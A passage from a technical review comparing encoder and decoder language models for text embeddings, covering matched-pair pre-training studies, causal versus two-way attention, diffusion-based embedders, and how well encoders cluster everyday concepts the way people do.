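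The Ettin encoders still beat the decoders at all six sizes, by about 2 to 4 points on MNLI and about 2 points on MS MARCO, a retrieval dataset built from Bing searches. The 400-million-parameter encoder even beats the 1-billion-parameter decoder, by 42.24 to 41.70 on MS MARCO and 91.3 to 89.9 on MNLI. This last comparison is slightly unfair to the larger decoder, which was pre-trained on a third as much text because Weller and colleagues ran short of computing time.

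### Matched pairs after full embedding training

Okada and colleagues' study is the most direct test of embeddings. They compared an encoder based on ModernBERT's design with a decoder based on Llama's, matching the tokenizer, text, training settings and number of parameters outside the token table. They pre-trained the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power.

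Every model then went through two stages of contrastive training, first on about 44 million loosely matched English pairs (or 43 million Japanese ones) and then on about a million labelled examples (630,000 in Japanese). All the embeddings used mean pooling. The decoders used two-way attention from the start of contrastive training. They did not go through MNTP, the masked-prediction stage in LLM2Vec, because it would have given them more language training than the encoders.

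They also applied the same contrastive training to a third model, Sarashina2.2, a decoder already pre-trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens of Japanese and English. It appears in the table as the pre-trained decoder. The averages weight the five kinds of task equally.

| Setting | Model | Average | Retrieval | STS | Classification | Reranking | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5 billion | Encoder | 62.07 | 61.11 | 80.61 | 55.38 | 65.11 | 48.15 |
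| | Matched decoder | 57.13 | 50.17 | 77.67 | 52.96 | 56.99 | 47.85 |
| | Pre-trained decoder | 62.81 | 55.47 | 83.44 | 58.50 | 66.82 | 49.80 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | Encoder | 63.51 | 60.52 | 81.61 | 57.92 | 67.04 | 50.47 |
| | Matched decoder | 61.50 | 56.38 | 79.14 | 55.63 | 64.66 | 51.70 |
| | Pre-trained decoder | 66.36 | 65.03 | 83.16 | 61.90 | 71.37 | 50.34 |
| English, 0.5 billion | Encoder | 53.66 | 40.32 | 76.04 | 67.31 | 42.93 | 41.69 |
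| | Matched decoder | 52.12 | 37.31 | 74.10 | 66.28 | 42.29 | 40.63 |
| | Pre-trained decoder | 56.54 | 42.62 | 78.91 | 72.45 | 45.39 | 43.35 |
| English, 1 billion | Encoder | 54.77 | 42.27 | 76.72 | 68.53 | 43.87 | 42.46 |
| | Matched decoder | 52.93 | 39.04 | 75.45 | 66.42 | 42.47 | 41.28 |
| | Pre-trained decoder | 57.56 | 44.90 | 79.78 | 73.49 | 45.98 | 43.64 |

The encoder beats the matched decoder in 19 of the 20 comparisons, losing only on Japanese clustering at the larger size. Its average lead is almost 5 points for Japanese at 0.5 billion parameters, mainly because of retrieval and reranking, and between 1.5 and 2 points in the other three settings. I'd put more weight on those three, since the table has only one trained model of each kind per setting.

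The result doesn't depend on Llama's design. Okada and colleagues repeated the English 0.5-billion test with decoders built like Mistral and Qwen2.5, which scored 0.96 and 1.93 points below the encoder.

The researchers also fine-tuned each model on ordinary language tasks before the contrastive stages. After this fine-tuning, the English 1-billion-parameter encoder led its matched decoder by 7.7 points on a similarity dataset. After contrastive training, its lead averaged only 1.3 points across nine similarity datasets. The decoder had a causal mask in the first test but not in the second, so either the contrastive training or the change in attention could explain the smaller gap. Either way, a large deficit soon after pre-training doesn't have to persist in the finished embeddings.

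In those fine-tuning tests, the models' ranking on similarity, inference and commonsense questions matched their ranking by average embedding score in all four settings. Their ranking at finding an answer inside a passage did not, because the Japanese encoders beat even the pre-trained decoders there. Okada and colleagues conclude that embedding quality depends more on understanding whole sentences than on locating words. That is plausible, but the pre-trained decoder comes first on almost everything, so the agreement across four settings is weaker evidence than it might seem. The mismatch on finding answers is also a reason not to treat the huge question-answering gap in the earlier study as a sign of how embeddings will compare.

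For the English pair of 0.5-billion-parameter models, Okada and colleagues also applied the contrastive stages to partly pre-trained models. The encoder led by 2.1 points after about 25% of the first pre-training stage, by 1.9 after 50%, and by 1.5 after all the pre-training. With a quarter of the text, the encoder scored 51.9, almost the same as the decoder with all of it (52.1).

Training on more text is unlikely to close the gap. The gap shrinks by roughly 0.3 points per doubling, and at that rate it would reach zero after five more doublings, at about 320 billion tokens. But in the Ettin results, the 400-million-parameter decoder still trails by 2.3 points on retrieval after 2 trillion tokens. The trend itself is also uneven, because its final measurement includes a second pre-training stage, on Wikipedia, that the two earlier ones lack.

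### How much a large pre-trained decoder gains

The pre-trained decoder has the best average in every setting. It beats the matched decoder by 4.4 to 5.7 points and the encoder by 0.7 to 2.9. The pre-trained decoder is therefore usually the best choice among these models, even though masking works better for training a new model from scratch on the same text.

However, Sarashina2.2 had seen 500 to 1,000 times as much text as the encoders it beat, so its win can't be credited to next-word training. That much extra text outweighed the encoders' advantage, but an encoder pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens might well have done better still.

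The one exception is Japanese retrieval at 0.5 billion parameters, where the encoder scores 61.11 and the pre-trained decoder 55.47. Okada and colleagues therefore suggest that a compact encoder may be the better choice when retrieval is the priority. The evidence for this is weak, because the pre-trained decoder scores higher on retrieval in the other three settings, including by 4.5 points in Japanese at the larger size.

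The amount of pre-training text doesn't fully explain the gain either. Okada and colleagues adapted two more 0.5-billion-parameter decoders for English, Qwen2.5 and InstructLM. Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens and InstructLM on about 100 billion, less than 1% as many. The differences they report imply average scores of 57.2 for Qwen2.5 and 57.7 for InstructLM.

Okada and colleagues suggest that the quality and mix of the text also matter. InstructLM's developers added instructions and matching responses to ordinary web text, and these pairs somewhat resemble the questions and answers in contrastive training. Pre-training may also have steeply diminishing returns for small embedding models. A very useful comparison would be an encoder trained on 100 billion tokens, the same amount as InstructLM, and then put through the same contrastive stages.

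### What changes during adaptation

The pre-trained decoder becomes a fairly good embedding model almost immediately. In the English 1-billion setting, its correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.84 in the first 100 steps, and the rest of the training added little. To see whether the decoder had learned to use later words by then, Okada and colleagues measured how much of its attention goes to them:

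$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j>n}\alpha_{n,j}$$

Here α is the attention weight from token *n* to token *j*. *F* is 0 with a causal mask and close to 0.5 when attention is spread evenly over a long text. The decoder's *F* was 0.39 at step 100 but kept changing until about step 3,000, when it reached 0.62. The embeddings therefore improved well before the attention stopped changing.

Okada and colleagues take this to mean that removing the mask may not fully undo the effects of causal pre-training. Their other measurements make it hard to connect those effects to the amount of attention on later words. On that measure, the matched decoder ended at 0.45 and the encoder at 0.44, yet the encoder's embeddings were better. Among the 0.5-billion-parameter models, InstructLM ended at 0.22 and Qwen2.5 at 0.52, yet their embeddings were about equally good. How a model uses the later words could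 still matter, but this measure can't capture that.

Two standard measures of the embeddings' geometry didn't explain the differences either. Alignment is the average squared distance between the vectors of matching texts, and uniformity measures how widely the vectors of different texts spread out. For vectors scaled to length 1, the usual definitions are

$$\ell_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|e_i-e_i^{+}\|^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|e_i-e_j\|^2}$$

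Lower scores are better on both measures. If all pairs of different texts had the same cosine *c*, the squared distance between their embeddings would be 2 − 2*c* and the uniformity would be −4(1 − *c*). The uniformity would be −4 if the embeddings were at right angles and 0 if they were identical.

Contrastive training should spread vectors out, but it drew them closer together in the models that Okada and colleagues trained from scratch. The Japanese 0.5-billion-parameter encoder's uniformity score rose from −1.80 to −0.99, roughly equivalent to the typical cosine between different texts rising from 0.55 to 0.75. Among the finished 0.5-billion-parameter models, the matched decoder had the best alignment but the worst benchmark scores. Geometric measures like these are therefore a poor substitute for testing the embeddings on real tasks.

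### Next-word training first, then masking

Decoders learn faster early in pre-training. The table shows retrieval scores for 610-million-parameter models from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, taken at different points in pre-training and then given the same short fine-tuning.

| Pre-training tokens | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 billion | 30.55 | 47.77 |
| about 12 billion | 54.50 | 65.22 |
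| about 24 billion | 66.33 | 70.95 |
| about 47 billion | 76.16 | 75.56 |
| about 95 billion | 79.26 | 76.05 |

A likely reason is that the decoder learns from about two and a half times as many predictions on the same text. The decoder gains little after 47 billion tokens, whereas the encoder keeps improving. The decoders were also easier to fine-tune because their scores depended less on the learning rate.

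This suggests starting with next-word training and finishing with masking. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried several ways of splitting the same total number of training steps between the two. The first four rows below use the full 100 billion tokens, and the last row uses about 28 billion.

| Share of next-word training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 87.00 | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.06 | 83.58 |
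| Finding names in text | 92.21 | 93.07 | 92.89 | 92.92 | 92.69 |
| Question answering | 62.77 | 67.77 | 59.51 | 61.41 | 42.09 |
| Retrieval | 79.55 | 79.88 | 79.67 | 79.79 | 76.20 |
| Retrieval, shorter training | 69.90 | 74.94 | 75.22 | 74.99 | 72.77 |

Models trained on next-word prediction for the first quarter of training and on masking for the rest beat models trained only on masking on all four kinds of task. So next-word training doesn't seem to do lasting harm, at least if plenty of masked training follows. For retrieval, though, the benefit was about 5 points with 28 billion training tokens but only 0.3 with 100 billion, which is well within the margin of error.

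### Can masking turn a finished decoder into an encoder?

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also started from finished 610-million-parameter models, as anyone adapting a downloaded decoder must. They gave a decoder and an encoder the same amount of extra masked training. Each cell gives the score of the model that began as a decoder, then the score of the model that was always an encoder.

| Extra masked training | Sentence classification | Question answering | Retrieval |
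|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.58 / 87.00 | 42.09 / 62.77 | 76.20 / 79.55 |
| about 5 billion tokens | 85.39 / 87.08 | 47.85 / 63.56 | 78.57 / 80.42 |
| about 28 billion tokens | 87.84 / 87.61 | 63.21 / 66.57 | 80.27 / 79.92 |
| about 52 billion tokens | 88.40 / 87.47 | 66.62 / 67.66 | 80.70 / 80.45 |

After the longest conversion, the former decoder is ahead on classification, about equal on retrieval and a point behind on question answering. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that adapting an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

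Weller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They converted each Ettin decoder into an encoder by training it with MNTP on 50 billion tokens (a third as many for the largest decoder), and they also trained each encoder further as a decoder.

| Model | MS MARCO, 400 million | MNLI, 400 million | MS MARCO, 1 billion | MNLI, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 42.24 | 91.3 | 43.35 | 91.8 |
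| Decoder | 39.93 | 88.2 | 41.70 | 89.9 |
| Decoder converted to encoder | 41.44 | 87.6 | 43.24 | 89.0 |
| Encoder converted to decoder | 39.69 | 89.4 | 40.77 | 90.5 |

Converting the decoders closed about two-thirds of the retrieval gap at 400 million parameters and nearly all of it at 1 billion, where the remaining difference of 0.11 is too small to mean much. However, conversion slightly lowered their MNLI scores. The converted decoders fell short of the original encoders even though only the decoders had extra training in this comparison and so had seen more text.

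The order of training affects the two tasks differently. On MNLI, the model that started as an encoder beats the one that started as a decoder, even after both have switched. On retrieval, the model that finished with masked training does better. This holds at all six sizes. The retrieval result is more relevant to embeddings, and on retrieval the two studies are much closer than their conclusions suggest.

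Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of pre-training. They argue that next-word training starts fast and still benefits from this at 100 billion tokens, but no longer does at 2 trillion.

The learning curves and the shrinking benefit of next-word training for retrieval both fit this explanation. The largest Ettin pair may also support it, since it was trained on a third of the usual text and its converted decoder came closer to the encoder than the 400-million-parameter one did. Other results fit less well. In the experiments that split a fixed budget, the benefit of next-word training for question answering grew from about 2 points with 28 billion tokens to 5 with 100 billion, and the benefit for classification didn't shrink either. Okada and colleagues' encoder was also ahead with only 2.5 billion tokens of pre-training, so the decoder's fast start may not last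 through full contrastive training.

The length of the conversion relative to the original training could explain at least as much. Weller and colleagues' conversion was only 2.5% as long as the pre-training. In the other study, the two successful conversions were 29% and 52% as long. After the shortest one, at 5%, the former decoder still trailed the encoder on classification, question answering and retrieval. So the two studies roughly agree when the proportions are similar. A decoder trained on 2 trillion tokens may need more than 50 billion further tokens for the conversion to succeed.

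Weller and colleagues also hid fewer tokens during conversion, 15% against the other team's 40%. That may have been too few, since Boizard and colleagues got their best results from MNTP with 30% or 40% hidden. Weller and colleagues' Ettin decoders also scored much higher on MNLI before conversion (88.2 at 400 million parameters, against 75.5 for the other team's 610-million-parameter decoder), so they had less room to improve.

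Weller and colleagues released checkpoints of each Ettin model, saved every 8.5 billion tokens, so other researchers could test these explanations. They could convert a decoder that has seen 100 billion tokens and another that has seen 2 trillion, using the same masking rate and the same 50 billion tokens for both. If only the first caught up with its encoder, the amount of earlier training would be the likely cause. They could then convert the second for longer to see whether it caught up too.

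*ModernGBERT* compared German encoders trained from scratch with German decoders converted by LLM2Vec. According to *TabiBERT*, a 2025 paper on a Turkish encoder, the purpose-built encoders performed better for their size. Okada and colleagues point out that the German models differed in size.

Weller and colleagues also support their view with *mmBERT* (2025), which introduces a multilingual encoder. In its tests, the decoder Gemma 3 270M scored 69.0 on XNLI, the multilingual version of MNLI, much worse than even the small version of mmBERT. But Gemma was fine-tuned as an ordinary decoder, so the result is weak evidence about conversion. After the fuller BidirLM conversion, the same decoder matched the larger mmBERT-base.

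### What the matched studies still leave open

Even in these pairs, the encoder learns from fewer predictions than the decoder. This difference should make the encoder worse, so it can't easily explain why the encoder wins.

Okada and colleagues' pairs also differ inside their layers. In two of every three layers, their encoder attends only to a window of 128 tokens, and their decoder uses a different arrangement of keys and values. The window helps make the encoder 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast and could also affect quality. The other two studies used the same layers for both kinds of model and still found an encoder advantage, so layer design is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

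Using the same training recipe for both models could still favour the encoder, because Weller and colleagues based theirs on the recipe for ModernBERT, an encoder. They address this concern by showing that their decoders do well on the tasks decoders are normally used for. Their largest decoder averages 59.0 on ten language tasks, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, so poor decoder training is unlikely to explain the gap.

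The most important limit of these comparisons is model size, since none of the matched models has more than about 1 billion parameters, while the best embedding models have 4 to 12 billion. The trends don't agree well enough to extrapolate. In the study by Okada and colleagues, the gap between encoders and decoders grows slightly in English as the models get larger, but shrinks by more than half in Japanese. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, it grows for classification and shrinks for retrieval.

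Weller and colleagues expect a 3-billion-parameter encoder would probably beat the decoders with 7 billion or more parameters that top the leaderboards. Their results with small models make this a reasonable guess, but testing it would require training a much larger encoder. For now, the nearest substitutes are diffusion language models, which also learn to restore hidden words with two-way attention and already exist at those sizes.

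## Is the cause one-way attention or the next-token objective?

Unlike the decoders, the encoders in the matched studies learn by filling in missing tokens and attend in both directions. Removing a decoder's causal mask before contrastive training doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, because the decoder has already been pre-trained with both one-way attention and the next-token objective. Either could therefore explain the gap that Okada and colleagues still found. The closest evidence suggests that one-way attention during pre-training is the larger cause, but it comes from fine-tuning on language tasks, and apparently nobody has run the same test on embeddings.

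Developers pair next-token prediction with the causal mask because the model could otherwise copy the next token from its input. Masked language modelling doesn't have this problem, so a model can learn to fill gaps with either one-way or two-way attention. Next-token prediction can also be combined with some two-way attention in a prefix language model, which uses two-way attention over the opening of each text and predicts only the rest.

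### Varying the objective and the attention separately

In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) trained 24 models with these combinations and some mixtures of them. The models had 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and each learned from 100 billion tokens of the same text. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on six GLUE tasks, once with causal attention and once with two-way attention. The table shows the average accuracy at 355 million parameters.

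| Pre-training objective | Attention in pre-training | Attention afterwards | GLUE accuracy | Tested for embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | causal | causal | 85.8 | yes, as in Qwen3 Embedding |
| Next token | causal | two-way | 77.1 | yes, as in the matched studies |
| Next token | two-way for the opening | causal | 85.8 | apparently not |
| Next token | two-way for the opening | two-way | 86.2 | apparently not |
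| Masked | causal | causal | 85.2 | apparently not |
| Masked | causal | two-way | 85.1 | apparently not |
| Masked | two-way | causal | 81.0 | only by adding the mask at test time |
| Masked | two-way | two-way | 88.0 | yes, in ordinary encoders |

The ordinary encoder beats the ordinary decoder by 2.2 points. The model that learned to fill gaps under a causal mask lets us split that lead into two parts:

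$$88.0-85.8=\underbrace{(85.2-85.8)}_{\text{objective}}+\underbrace{(88.0-85.2)}_{\text{attention}}=-0.6+2.8$$

Changing the objective alone didn't help, and the change in attention accounts for the whole lead. At 125 million parameters, the change in objective contributed −0.9 to the lead and the change in attention contributed +1.7.

To train the masked model with causal attention, Artetxe and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and moved them to the end of the document, where they could attend to every visible word despite the causal mask. The model therefore predicted each hidden word from the words on both sides of it, but the vectors of the visible words still drew only on earlier ones. Predicting from both sides evidently isn't enough if most vectors draw on only one side. This model also learned from far fewer predictions than the decoder, so with an equal number of predictions the −0.6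 might have become a small gain.

The training objective still matters when a model has two-way attention. The prefix model gained little from two-way attention, and a version also trained to restore hidden words scored slightly higher, at 86.7. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that a model needs training in predicting words from the context on both sides to use two-way attention well.

At 6.7 billion parameters, far larger than any model in the matched embedding studies, the encoder still leads by 2.4 points (91.0 to 88.6). Not all of this lead would carry over to embeddings. The encoder is 5.1 points ahead at recognising paraphrases and 6.5 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.4 ahead at judging grammar and 0.1 at classifying film reviews. In the paraphrase and inference tasks, the model reads both sentences together, so the encoder can use the second sentence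 when representing words in the first. It can't do this when each sentence is embedded separately.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model generates text without working from left to right. During training, its developers pick a random masking rate *t* between 0 and 1 for each text, hide about that share of the tokens, and have the model restore them with two-way attention. The loss is that of masked language modelling, weighted by 1/*t*:

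$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

In a 1,000-token text, a masking rate of 0.1 hides about 100 tokens, each counted ten times, and a rate of 0.5 hides about 500, each counted twice. The model generates text by starting with a row of placeholders and filling them in over several steps.

A diffusion language model is in effect an encoder that can also generate text, so learning to generate text doesn't require one-way attention. But diffusion models differ from decoders in both objective and attention, so comparing the two can't show which one causes any difference in embedding quality.

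In *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DiffEmbed, an embedding model, from Dream, a diffusion model with seven billion parameters. They compared it with three decoders after the same short contrastive training, on about 10,000 or 16,000 examples depending on the test. "Masked stage" below means the decoder first went through MNTP, the masked training in LLM2Vec.

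| Model | Long documents | Reasoning-heavy retrieval | Instruction-following retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffEmbed | 62.2 | 33.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, masked stage | 42.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B, masked stage | 58.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B, no masked stage | 52.8 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, masked stage | 55.9 | 27.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no masked stage | 52.8 | 30.6 | 16.6 |

The paper's abstract reports DiffEmbed's advantage as 20% on long documents, 8% on reasoning and 2% on following instructions. These figures are its lead in points over Llama 3, which does much worse on long documents than the other two decoders. Mistral scores within 4 points of DiffEmbed on long documents and slightly higher on following instructions. On 15 standard MTEB tasks, DiffEmbed averages 65.0, a little below Llama 3 (66.4) and Mistral (65.5).

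Qwen2.5 is the fairest comparison because Dream's developers started from that model. DiffEmbed beats the better Qwen2.5 version in each column by 6.3, 2.6 and 4.3 points. However, Dream was also trained on another 580 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues argue that this extra training mostly changed how the model generates, since Qwen2.5 had already been trained on trillions of tokens. But it is about 11 times as much masked training as the longest conversion in the matched studies.

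The decoders in this comparison also use two-way attention, because the researchers removed the models' causal masks before contrastive training. The results therefore show the benefit of long rather than brief training with two-way attention, but not how DiffEmbed would compare with a decoder that kept its mask.

Zhang and colleagues also added a causal mask at test time. DiffEmbed's score at finding problems that use the same theorem fell from 48.3 to 0.7, and Mistral's fell from 33.7 to 9.6. They take this as evidence that two-way attention is critical for such tasks. But both models had learned to make embeddings without the mask, so adding it only at test time could greatly lower their scores even if a model trained with it would do well. On coding problems, adding the mask raised Mistral's score from 20.7 to 34.9.

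A closer match comes from *Diffusion-Pretrained Dense and Contextual Embeddings* (Eslami, Gaiduk and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the search company Perplexity. They turned the decoder Qwen3-0.6B into a diffusion model by training it on about 250 billion more tokens. They then gave the diffusion model and the original decoder, which kept its mask, the same short contrastive training. The table gives both models' average scores on 12 English retrieval tasks.

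| Model | Last-token pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder, causal attention | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Diffusion version, two-way attention | 39.7 | 40.6 |

When each version uses its best pooling method, the diffusion version leads by only 0.7 points, and the extra text alone could explain that. Its advantage appears only with mean pooling, as we would expect if two-way attention mainly improves the vectors of early tokens. The results also vary by dataset, with the diffusion version scoring 4 points higher on financial questions but more than 5 points lower on FEVER, where the task is to find evidence about factual claims.

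The finished models also score about the same on multilingual retrieval. Perplexity's 4-billion-parameter model scores 69.66, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which started from the same decoder family but kept its one-way attention, scores 69.60. In *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026), a study of Ukrainian documents, the Perplexity model did much worse than the best Qwen3 models, but only 0.4% of its diffusion training text was in Ukrainian.

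### Removing the mask from a finished decoder

Removing the mask that makes attention one-way does not always improve embeddings. In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several decoders contrastively with and without the mask and compared them on 30 MTEB datasets. Removing it lowered most models' scores. Mistral-7B was the exception, as in LLM2Vec.

One method keeps the decoder's one-way attention but uses a small encoder, with 110 million parameters, to turn the whole text into one vector. The decoder receives this vector as an extra token before the text. Every word can attend to that token, so even early words get some information about later ones. The final embedding joins the hidden states of the extra token and the end marker.

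On the same 30 datasets, adding the extra token raised the score by 0.4 points for S-LLaMA 1.3B and 0.6 for Mistral. This suggests that a contrastively trained decoder loses little from missing later context on ordinary tasks, although the extra token is a single vector and can't replace full access to the later words.

Removing the causal mask from the Causal2Vec models lowered their scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Lin and colleagues see this as further evidence against changing the attention. However, these differences are small for experiments with a single random seed, and the extra token already supplied some of the context that two-way attention would add. Training also cut texts off at 512 tokens, which gave the models little exposure to long documents.

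These decoders were also not trained to predict masked tokens. When BehnamGhader and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 two-way attention and added this training step, it scored about a point higher after training on labelled pairs. The two findings are compatible if a decoder must be trained to use two-way attention before it helps.

*Learn Before Represent* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for keeping the causal mask. The method first teaches a decoder about a specialist field such as medicine. The model reads a question followed by a few "bottleneck" tokens, then writes the answer while attending only to those tokens and the answer so far, so it has to compress the question into the bottleneck tokens. The last bottleneck token later provides the embedding.

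After this stage, contrastive training scored 75.59 on medical retrieval with the causal mask and 64.35 without it. After ordinary generative training, the mask made practically no difference (54.91 with it, 55.04 without). Liang and colleagues argue that two-way attention disrupts the compression the model learned under the mask. This explanation is plausible, and it would limit the finding to models with this kind of training.

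But the numbers look unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, 75.59 and 64.35 are the Recall@10 and nDCG@10 of a single model that had only contrastive training. The main results also list a medical Recall@10 of 97.8 for the full causal method. The 11-point difference may therefore be a copying error and deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

### Why a change of mask can do damage

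A decoder is not trained to attend to later words. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this in terms of relative position. If token *i* attends to token *j*, the offset is *i* − *j*. A causal mask allows only offsets of zero or more during training, so removing it introduces negative offsets that the model has not been trained to handle.

The later words also take attention away from the earlier ones, because attention weights must add up to one. Suppose the exponentials of a token's scores are 6 and 2 for the two words it can attend to, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If removing the mask adds two later words with exponentials of 4 each, the old weights halve to 0.375 and 0.125. The next layer then receives an unfamiliar mixture, and the effect can build up through the network. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* found a similar effect in Llama models. Two-way attention improved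 the use of later context but weakened the use of earlier context, and contrastive training helped keep both.

In *Look Both Ways and No Sink*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the Causal2Vec team) show where in the network this happens. They removed the mask from some layers of trained decoders, starting at the top, without further training. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, this helped until they had changed about 19, and then performance fell sharply.

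They explain this with attention sinks, where most of each token's attention goes to the first token of the text. In TinyLlama this starts at the fourth layer. Removing the mask from a layer with a sink changes little, because most of the attention still goes to the first token. Attention is more spread out in the lowest three layers, so removing the mask there changes much more.

The sink also stops a model from making full use of later words. Lin and colleagues found that removing the mask worked better when they also blocked attention to the first token in the upper layers. For E5-Mistral, an embedding model trained with the mask on, the average score on 15 MTEB tasks rose from 68.4 to 70.9 when they removed the mask from some layers, and to 74.0 when they also blocked the first token in some of them. But they chose the number of layers separately for each task. They also averaged the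 token embeddings of a model trained with last-token pooling, which probably lowered the starting score.

Changing the attention mask for fine-tuning can hurt encoders as well as decoders. In the GLUE tests, the 355-million-parameter decoder lost 8.7 points when Artetxe and colleagues removed its mask, and the encoder lost 7.0 when they added one. The masked model with causal attention lost almost nothing when they removed the mask, perhaps because it had already learned to attend from hidden words to words from later in the text. *BERT* (2018) reports the same mismatch in a small left-to-right model, which kept its one-way attention during fine-tuning for that reason.

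The clash is therefore a good explanation for why removing the causal mask can fail, but it isn't an argument for one-way pre-training. It also seems largely temporary, since enough masked training can bring a decoder close to an encoder on retrieval. It may still explain part of the gap in the study by Okada and colleagues, whose decoders switched to two-way attention without masked training.

### Where two-way attention matters most

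Long documents are the strongest case for two-way attention. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the model must find the document that contains a particular fact. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the limit in training, DiffEmbed found the right one 86.8% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Qwen2.5 with the masked stage. On longer documents, both found it only 20.0% of the time. On four more realistic tasks, such as finding the story that answers a question, DiffEmbed led by about 6 to 9 points.

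Two-way attention should also matter when each passage of a document gets its own embedding but that embedding needs to reflect the whole document. On a benchmark of such passages, the contextual version of Perplexity's 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.0, while the version that embeds each passage alone scored 58.8. But the contextual version was also trained specifically for this task, and Eslami and colleagues didn't test an equivalent model with one-way attention.

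Tasks that use the vectors of individual words can gain even more from two-way attention. In the experiments without training, it raised E5-Mistral's score at finding names in text from 57.9 to 85.2, compared with a gain of less than 6 points on the MTEB tasks. The vector for "Washington" has to show whether it means a person or a place, and the clue may come later in the sentence. A text embedding can often get the same information from the vectors of other words. For short texts and standard similarity tests, two-way attention makes little difference once a model has had contrastive training.

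### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing comparison needs three models of the same size, trained from random weights on the same text:

- one with next-token prediction and causal attention
- one with masked prediction and causal attention
- one with masked prediction and two-way attention

Researchers would then put each model through the same large-scale contrastive training twice, once with each kind of attention, and compare the better version of each. This would keep most of the damage from changing the attention mask out of the comparison. If the masked model with causal attention scored about the same as the decoder, one-way attention would be the main cause of the encoder's advantage. If it matched the encoder instead, the main cause would be the next-token objective.

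The masked model with causal attention should have its hidden tokens at the end of the sequence, as in the GLUE study. Otherwise it would predict each hidden token only from the tokens before it, which is almost next-token prediction. The decoder should also learn from no more predictions than the two masked models. Researchers could ensure this by hiding 30% of the tokens in the masked models and counting the decoder's loss at only a random 30% of positions.

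Training a causal model and a two-way model on the same amount of text wouldn't take the same amount of computation. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) counts *n*(*n* + 1)/2 attention links per layer for a causal model and *n*² for a two-way one. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that is about 8.4 million links against 16.8 million. A thorough study would therefore report results for equal text and for equal computation, use several random seeds, and score short and long documents separately.

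A small first test would take little compute, because Okada and colleagues already have a matched encoder and decoder with 0.5 billion parameters and only 10 billion tokens of pre-training. The test would need just one more model, pre-trained with masked prediction and a causal mask.

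## Do encoders represent everyday concepts more as people do?

Most of the tests so far compare sentences or documents, but models can also be tested on single concepts such as "robin" and "bird". Psychologists have collected data since the 1970s on how people group such concepts. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared such data with the vectors of more than 40 language models. They conclude that encoders match people better than much larger decoders do, and they suggest that understanding language and generating it may need different architectures. BERT does very well in their tests, but on several measures two other encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, do no better than the best decoders, so the evidence for a general encoder advantage is weak.

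### Sorting words into categories

The human data come from three classic studies, two by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (48 items in 1973 and 552 in 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (449 items in 1978). Together they cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as fruit, furniture and clothing. People rated how good an example of its category each item was. For instance, they rated an orange a very good example of a fruit and a squash a poor one.

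Most of the models are decoders, with up to 72 billion parameters. The masked encoders are BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, with 304 to 355 million parameters each. Shani and colleagues also count the text halves of two CLIP models as encoders. OpenAI trained these models to match captions with images. Word2Vec and GloVe are older baselines.

The researchers took each item's static embedding, and also its hidden state at every layer after putting it in a short sentence such as "This is a robin." If the tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that looks for a chosen number of clusters whose members lie as close as possible to the cluster's centre. They asked for as many clusters as people had categories, and measured the match by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

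$$\text{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)-\bar I}{\tfrac12\left(H(U)+H(V)\right)-\bar I}$$

Here *I*(*U*;*V*) is the information, in bits, that a model's clusters *U* give about the human categories *V*, *Ī* is the average for random clusters of the same sizes, and *H* is the entropy of a grouping. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

For example, if four birds and four fruits are split into two clusters, each with three items of one kind and one of the other, knowing an item's cluster gives 0.189 bits about its category. Random clusters would give 0.115 bits on average, so the AMI is (0.189 − 0.115)/(1 − 0.115), or about 0.08. Misplacing two of the eight items removes nearly all the score, so an AMI of 0.5 is a fairly good match.

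The models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating decoders 100 times its size, even though taking the best layer favours large decoders, which have many more layers to choose from. Word2Vec and GloVe also scored about as well as many modern decoders at their best layer.

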